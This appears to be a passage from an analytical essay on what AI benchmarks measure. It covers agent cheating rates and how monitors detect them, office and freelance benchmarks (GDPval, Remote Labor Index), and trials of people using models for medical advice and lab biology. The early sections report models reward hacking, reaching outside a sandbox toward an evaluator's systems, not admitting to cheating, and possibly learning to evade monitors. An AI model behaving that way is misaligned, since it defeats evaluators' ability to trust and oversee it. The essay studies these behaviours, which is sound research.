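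A tester could mix a few unsolvable tasks into any benchmark to check for cheating. A pass on any of them would show that the model cheats under those conditions, but no passes would not rule out cheating. If a model passed none of 20 such tasks, its cheating rate on them could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such a check by accident. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and its attempt to reach AISI's own testing systems from outside set off a security alert but did no damage.

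### Rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often AI agents cheat. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 private scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller ones may be. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an uncertainty interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

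Other tests of this kind of cheating, which researchers usually call reward hacking, give very different ranges. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested agents that use tools, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks.

| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
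| *BAITBENCH* | 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) | 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Gray Swan | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on one test, and its successor had the highest cheating rate on another. The models may differ, but differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. Within *BAITBENCH*, the cheating rate ranged from 16.3% on one family of tasks to 82.5% on another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted shortcuts in 21 text games, found that a model's cheating rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another. A low rate on Gray Swan's tracker is therefore good evidence of how a model behaves in situations like the tracker's 25 scenarios, but weaker evidence of how it behaves in other work.

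Researchers also disagree about whether stronger models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, but found no clear relation between cheating and capability.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ordinary work by replaying coding tasks from its own employees. In about one in 400 tasks, the model did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. This category includes inventing research results and uploading sensitive data without permission, so the rate is not directly comparable with METR's.

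### Instructions and harness

METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Zhong and colleagues measured this on the puzzles with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when instructed to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but 1% of the time when instructed to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. With the second instructions, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. Some of the cheating under the first instructions may have been a reasonable reading of an unclear request, since the model could not both follow the specification and pass all the tests.

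Stricter wording helped much less in two other cases. It lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, and a warning in *BAITBENCH* reduced cheating by only about six points. Kouremetis found a larger drop, from 33.0% of runs to 8.5%, with a prompt that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, but four of the 22 models cheated more. The neutral prompt in that study had not forbidden web searches, so the 33.0% includes runs in which a model looked up a published solution without breaking any stated rule.

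Changes to the harness can also greatly affect how often agents cheat. Giving agents a way to flag a faulty task and stop lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, though it lowered Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but agents solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised honest success from 80% to 83% and cheating from 33% to 38%.

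Agents that work in teams can also copy one another's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when they had no earlier work to see and had been told that passing the visible tests was enough. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. If agents in a benchmark can see each other's work, their runs are not independent, and the usual margins of error will be too narrow.

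### What transcripts can and cannot show

Evaluators mostly look for cheating in transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a run. A language model usually searches them first, and people then check what it flags. This works well for obvious cases, such as an agent that opens a published solution. In CAISI's records, attempts to cheat were much more common than successes, and evaluators could not have found the failed attempts from a score alone.

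Subtler cheats are harder to spot. Every pass in *ImpossibleBench* is a cheat, so Zhong and colleagues could measure how many AI monitors caught. The monitors caught 86% to 89% on the short puzzles but 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified breaking the instructions as keeping the software compatible with older versions, and the monitor accepted this explanation.

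METR's standard estimate counts cheating runs that reviewers miss as honest successes. If reviewers catch 60% of cheats and mark 12 runs, there were probably about 20 cheats, including eight that they missed. The estimate of 11.3 hours could therefore be too high as well as too low.

Asking a model whether it cheated does not reliably reveal cheating. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and reports that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected its published results.

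METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. The later GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in only 1.1% of runs on Gray Swan's tracker, but we can't tell from the rate alone whether this reflects better training, better concealment or easier scenarios.

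*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts whose use a program can detect, which reduces the reliance on transcripts. The program can reliably count uses of the planted shortcuts, but evaluators still have to find any others that an agent discovers.

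## Office and freelance work: single documents against whole paid projects

Even without cheating, a model's score can overstate its ability if the test leaves out the parts of the work that the model does badly. In autumn 2025, researchers released two benchmarks meant to measure economically valuable work. The best model came close to experienced professionals on GDPval, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed one project in 40.

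### Tasks written by professionals

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. They selected the occupations that pay the most in total wages and consist mostly of computer work. They then recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs.

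Each task has a request, often some reference files, and the finished work of a human professional. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises one example, in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a customer, using a spreadsheet of prices and looking up international standards online.

An expert in the same occupation scores a model by comparing its work with the human's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. For the 220 public tasks, each model did every task three times, and three experts judged each attempt. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time. Some experts may have guessed which work came from an AI, because Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name.

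Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons, which is near parity with the professionals but still below it. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. For example, if 14% of comparisons were ties and each side won half of the rest, such a model would score 57%.

Checking the work uses up much of the time saved, as it does with agents' patches. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who tries the model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, and reviewing its work took 109. The professional would then redo the 61% of tasks that the model lost, at an average of 404 minutes each. The average is then 360 minutes per task, 11% less than without the model. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since it treats every losing piece of work as useless.

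### Projects that clients had paid for

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected finished projects instead of writing their own tasks. They began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They dropped those that involve physical labour, take a long time to show results or produce something that graders can't easily examine in a web browser, such as back-end programming. Freelancers in the remaining categories then sold the researchers samples of past work, for an average of $41 each. After several rounds of checking, and with a few dozen projects added from other sources, the collection had 240 projects in 23 categories.

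Each project comes with the brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. For one project, the freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633.

Three graders independently judge whether the AI's work meets the brief as well as the human's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is limited evidence of reliability. Two graders who each accepted a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. More reassuringly, the researchers rechecked every piece of work that the graders had accepted.

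### The results side by side

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Median human time | 5 hours (public tasks) | 11.5 hours |
| Median value | $175 (public tasks) | $200 |
| Success | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls a tie | Most graders think a client would accept it as meeting the brief equally well |
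| Best result, autumn 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

The score of Manus, a commercial agent, corresponds to six of 240 projects, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 5%. GPT-5 scored 39.0% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, so the gap between the two tests is not due to comparing different models.

### Length

The freelance projects are longer, and the models' win rates on GDPval fell steadily as tasks got longer. But the median project is only 2.3 times as long as the median public GDPval task. If doubling a task's length halved the odds of success, roughly as in METR's time horizon curve, the extra length would lower a score of 47.6% to about 28%.

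The Remote Labor Index's own results also indicate that project length explains little of the gap. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that agents' success did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Agents still could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they could finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours.

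### Files and tools

The type of output explains much more. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index is largely visual and audio work. Mazeika and colleagues found that 46% of the agents' deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted files (some had several faults). Failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and houses that changed appearance from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

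The same weakness appeared in a milder form on GDPval, where over half of GPT-5's PDF files had stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to convert its documents to images and look at them before submitting, along with other checks. The squares disappeared, and the new instructions and changes to the harness together raised the win rate by about five points. A model can write a good report without looking at it, but is unlikely to produce a good animation that way.

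Weak elicitation also contributed to the low scores. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents tested on the Remote Labor Index had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Photoshop does not run on the Linux system they used, and some agents had to rely on a separate video generator that was bad at rendering text. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the testers provided more time and software.

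### Context and the standard of acceptance

Both tests supply everything the agent needs, so missing context can't explain the difference. But missing context is a reason to expect lower success in ordinary jobs than on either test. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data.

The research group Epoch AI has since tested models on its own staff's work, which requires them to gather context for themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two models scored 65% on average against a list of criteria. That is not the same as completing 65% of the tasks. In a later round that included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra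 at real work?*

The evidence suggests that a stricter standard of acceptance for whole projects does not explain the gap. Other experts re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost its GDPval comparison, and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Most of the other ratings were for work they found acceptable but weaker than the human's. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, only about 18% of all its work would have been unfit for use. Scoring GDPval by whether the work was usable would thus have raised GPT-5's score to about 82% and widened the gap. A slightly more lenient client would also still reject an empty file or a video that stops after eight seconds.

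### Choice of occupations

The two tests contain different types of file largely because they sample different parts of the economy. GDPval selects occupations by total wages, which favours large professions with a lot of paperwork. The Remote Labor Index samples work that people hire freelancers to do online, and it favours multimedia work because graders must be able to see or hear the result.

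The mix of tasks alone can produce a large gap between scores. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of written documents and 2% of multimedia projects. It would score about 54% on a test with nine documents for every multimedia project, and about 8% on a test with nine multimedia projects for every document. Each score would be correct for its own mix, but neither would measure the share of all computer work the agent could do.

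On GDPval, the best models approached parity in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model did poorly in some other sectors. Mazeika and colleagues went too far when they described most economically valuable remote work as far beyond the agents' capabilities. Their test leaves out tutoring, project management and anything else that involves talking to the client or working in a team, and it contains relatively little of the writing and research that models were already good at.

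### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The gap between scores on the two tests widened at first. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% on GDPval, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was still 4%. Scores on the Remote Labor Index then began to rise quickly.

| Date | Best model | Remote Labor Index | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
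| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also gives 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference of one project. The previous version of Fable, 5.1, scored 17.9%, less than half of Fable 5.2's score.

Part of the rise since 2025 comes from better elicitation. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it passed review or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 in the earlier tests described in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The Center did not report running older models with the new setup, so its results can't show how much of the rise came from better models.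 Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in a similar setup, but its larger budget may have helped.

Since the score has risen, the earlier low score can't be explained by a lasting feature of this kind of work. The projects are as long as they were in 2025, and clients still want 3D models and videos. File types explained well why agents failed in 2025, because those agents were bad at making and checking visual work, but they were a poor guide to how long agents would keep failing. Brand and Burnham expected this benchmark to take longer to saturate than GDPval, and they may still be right, since the best model fails on nearly 60% of the projects.

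### Newer GDPval scores

Mercor, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, has tested newer models on GDPval. According to its *Benchmarking methodology*, Mercor uses 213 of the 220 public tasks and grades the answers with a language model. It reports an average score instead of a win rate against professionals, so its figures cannot be compared with the 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro. Mercor has also added 132 tasks of its own, according to its *APEX Benchmarks*.

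| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 went from last place to first on the new tasks, losing 13 points while Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 27. If the new tasks were only harder, all five models should have lost roughly the same amount. As with the replacement questions for GSM8K, the uneven losses suggest that the public scores of some models are inflated. It's also possible that the new tasks happen to suit Fable 5. Mercor has an interest in the result, because low scores on new tasks make its evaluations look more necessary. The level of the public scores is also uncertain, since Mercor's *GDPval* page gives the highest as 79.9%.

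The AI grader is another reason for caution. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human graders accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, it accepted 18.8% and they accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models almost correctly. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are often bad at using the software needed to do so.

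### How much work benchmarks cover

In October 2026 Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* examined how much of the US economy is covered by benchmarks. It compares 29 benchmarks with a government database that divides American work into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. A language model matched each benchmark prompt to the tasks it resembles. A task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it, and an occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is covered.

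By this rule the benchmarks cover 208 occupations (23%) and 924 tasks (5%). Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Coverage is best in computing and mathematics, at 29 of 36 occupations, and much lower among healthcare practitioners, at 12 of 89. The benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks well but hardly cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work AI could affect about as much.

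The 90% figure is probably too high for all existing benchmarks. Mercor left out saturated benchmarks and limited the number in each field, and it acknowledges that any incomplete list understates coverage. It also used a language model to estimate working hours. Mercor sells evaluations, so it benefits from finding that more are needed. But *AI Agents for Human Work*, a separate project, also found that benchmarks for agents concentrate on programming, while 92.4% of employment is in other fields.

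In another respect, the counting rule is generous. The database lists 22 tasks for lawyers, and covering just one would be enough for the whole occupation to count as covered. Five prompts are also very few for measuring a capability. A model that succeeds at only 55% of a given kind of task has about a 5% chance of passing all five.

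## Medical advice and laboratory work: testing people who use the model

The office tasks and freelance projects gave the agent everything it needed in writing. A person who asks a chatbot about a headache has to decide which facts to mention and then how to interpret the answer. The model's knowledge is useful only if the person does both well enough, and a test of the model alone includes neither step. Two randomised trials therefore tested people using models, one on medical advice and the other on laboratory biology. In both, models that did very well on written questions gave their users little or no measurable advantage.

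*CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that advise patients, cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

### Ten scenarios and four groups

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK in autumn 2024. The first version of the paper appeared in April 2025.

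Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, choosing from five options that ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined they were at home with the symptoms in a scenario, chose one of the five options and named the conditions they had considered.

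The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each had a different model, which participants had to consult at least once per scenario. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses, with no more than two from any participant. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions.

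| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naming at least one relevant condition** | | | |
| Model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, in the final answer | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% |
| **Choosing the best course of action** | | | |
| Model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant, in the final answer | At most 44.2% | At most 44.2% | At most 44.2% |

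The control group did better than the chatbot users at naming relevant conditions. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so its success rate was at most about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. About 43% of all their answers were right, compared with 20% for guessing. The 600 responses per group were too few to reliably detect a difference of up to about six points.

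The gap is largest for naming conditions, where the models alone scored an average of 94.9% and their users at most 34.5%. But patients mainly need to know where to go for help and how soon, and the models alone got that right only 56.3% of the time. A participant who told the model everything and followed its advice exactly would still often have made the wrong choice, so some of the poor results on this question were due to the models rather than how people used them.

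### Where the conversations lost information

Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition appeared in 94.9% of the models' answers when they worked alone, in 68.6% of their conversations with participants, and in at most 34.5% of the participants' answers. The share fell by about 26 percentage points between the model alone and the conversations, and by at least 34 between the conversations and the participants' answers.

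Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

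The second loss occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking from the models' suggestions at random would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants were barely better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

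When a model named a relevant condition, the participant's final answer included one at most half the time. If participants had told the models everything but still kept only half of the relevant suggestions, about 47% of their answers would have included a relevant condition, roughly the same as in the control group. If they had told the models no more than they did but kept every relevant suggestion, 69% would have. More medical knowledge would have added little, because the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time on their own.

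### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict the result

The researchers also gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. MedQA is a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. The exam scores were largely unrelated to which scenarios people found difficult.

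Whoever writes an exam question has already picked out the relevant symptoms and put them in medical language, which patients find hard to do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this untested stage the "preformulation gap" and argues that anyone who uses exam scores to justify a medical chatbot is implicitly making a claim about it. *CARE-Bench* gives an example in which the right advice for a vague complaint depends on what the patient says next. Weakness on one side of the body would call for emergency care, but someone who had only skipped a meal and quickly recovered might need only brief self-care advice. The best first reply may therefore be a question, which a multiple-choice exam gives no credit for asking.

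Simulated patients make the tested model hold a conversation, but they did not reproduce the human results. Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for people. They also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right course of action or all chose a wrong one.

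The simulations were poor at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. For choosing a course of action, the slope of the line relating human to simulated scores was between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the model. At a slope of 0.33, if simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only about 10 points higher. For naming conditions, the slope was close to zero. A language model probably passes on the details of a scenario more completely than a person does, so the simulation leaves out much of the difficulty it was supposed to test.

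The participants in this trial were not ill, and each earned £2.25. People frightened by their own symptoms might describe them more carefully, or less clearly. But the stakes were equally low for the control group, so low stakes alone cannot easily explain why the chatbot users did worse at naming conditions. The age of the models is a greater limitation, because newer models may ask better questions than those in this 2024 trial.

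### Clinicians with a model in the background

GPT-4o gave better results in Kenya, where trained clinicians used it and did not have to ask it anything. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The tool reads the electronic record as the clinician fills it in, but the clinician makes every decision. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for optional advice, and a red alert that the clinician must read before continuing.

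Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool, and the study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing whether the clinician had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer for every 14 visits. These figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 55%.

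In the first month, clinicians who could see the tool's red alerts resolved only slightly more of the problems behind them than clinicians who could not. The effect grew after Penda arranged coaching by colleagues and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers, so the result is evidence for the tool and the coaching together.

The physicians saw only the written records, so they may have counted some improvements in note-taking as improvements in care. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians. Treatment errors were 13% lower in the AI group by the physicians' ratings and 22% lower by GPT-4.1's. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain.

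A second trial at Penda measured the effect on patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult, which still used GPT-4o, and analysed the results for 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's.

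Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, and put the effect at between 13 fewer treatment failures and one more per 1,000 patients. But only about 20 patients in 1,000 had a treatment failure, so preventing 13 would be a large improvement. They report that detecting modest effects on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

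As in the earlier study, experts rated the AI group's recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The experts thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in just 28% of cases. So trained users also failed to make full use of good advice, although this trial added no incentives to follow it.

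### Chatbots that lead the conversation

Another approach is to make the chatbot responsible for getting the information. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a trial that the Google Health app offered to 5,960 US adults. The trial compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an agent that takes the user through a fixed set of steps to prepare for a medical appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient's situation than the ordinary chatbot's, and about as safe. Participants who used an agent were more likely to say they felt prepared and knew what to ask.

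This supports the idea that the chatbot's design is part of the problem. But every group used AI, so the trial cannot show whether the agents are better than no chatbot. Feeling prepared is also weaker evidence than making a better decision, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. Software developers in METR's trial, for example, wrongly believed that AI had saved them time.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

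Biology has a similar gap between written tests and practical use. The main worry there is that a model could help someone without training to produce a biological weapon, and AI developers and governments test for this. One of the tests they use is the Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in 2025. It has 279 questions about practical laboratory work and troubleshooting experiments, 172 of which include images. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

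Expert virologists scored 22.2% on this test, and the best model in the original study did better than 94% of them. The experts' score looks low because an answer earns credit only if it identifies every true statement, and no false ones, in a list of four to ten. A person who judged each statement correctly 75% of the time would get about 24% (0.75^5) of five-statement questions right.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could help novices with such questions. Novices scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test with access to several models and 5.1% with only the internet. With the models, they did slightly better than the experts, although the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. Only ten people took the multiple-choice tests, alternating between the two conditions.

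Across all eight benchmarks in the study, accuracy was about 5% for novices without models and just over 17% for novices with them, or about three and a half times as high. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

Models working alone often scored even higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for instance, the models scored 49.2% alone, while novices using them scored 25.3%. As in the medical trial, people failed to get some of the correct answers that the models could produce alone. The novices still gained a great deal from the models, probably because each question was already written out and they could give it to the model in full.

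### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, made the comparison in a real laboratory. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave everyone four hours of training in how to use language models. They then randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the usual safety filters, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the results.

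Participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions in summer 2025. Their five tasks together represent the main skills needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

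Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The table gives the results for each task. The success rates, except those for cell culture, are calculated from the differences and ratios in the paper.

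| Task | With models | Internet only | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | +4.2 | −8.6 to +16.9 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.6 | −1.8 to +28.1 |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 | −14.9 to +9.2 |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | +6.3 | −5.2 to +17.8 |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | +3.8 | −5.6 to +13.4 |

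The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes zero. If models made no difference and the tasks were independent, the model group would do better on at least four of them 19% of the time. The best evidence of a benefit is for cell culture, which the model group also completed about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference on that task was statistically significant.

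Hong and colleagues also broke the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the internet-only group completed the step. This count overstates the evidence because someone who fails an early step cannot complete the later ones, so the steps are not independent. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high in the model group, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people can do a task with the internet alone, that estimate implies that about 28% can do it with models, with a range from 15% to 52%. The researchers added the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

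### Why the models helped so little

A written test does not measure manual skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words.

Novices may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. The benchmarks' questions, in contrast, came from experts, who wrote them in technical language. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a model could have checked photographs of their work for problems. But heavier users did no better at cell culture, so using the models more might not have helped.

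Some of the failures came from the models, which often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials in the cloning task. The model group submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but took about as long to submit a correct one. By the end of the trial, the model group had become less convinced that the models helped, while those without models had become more convinced that models would have helped them.

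### What the null result supports

The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. The researchers calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds from a base rate of 6.6% would raise the completion rate to 12.3%, and tripling them would raise it to 17.4%.

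If models have no effect, a trial like this finds no significant benefit at least 95% of the time. If they double the odds, it finds none 64% of the time. If an evaluator had thought these two possibilities equally likely, the null result would therefore raise the probability of no effect only from 50% to about 60%. If the alternative were that models triple the odds, the probability of no effect would rise to 78%. The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

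The models have also changed since then. Participants began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and received GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held people back in the cloning task, and people have had more practice using models.

### Two readings for safety policy

On one reading, written tests overstate the risk. Models outscored most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and ten novices using such models matched experts on it. But when 77 novices used similar models in a laboratory, they completed no more of the core work than people with a search engine. A policy that used the test score to measure what an untrained person could produce would have been badly wrong in summer 2025. The trial was also easier in some ways than doing such work outside a trial, because it supplied the laboratory and materials,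 simplified some tasks and did not require participants to combine the steps into one project.

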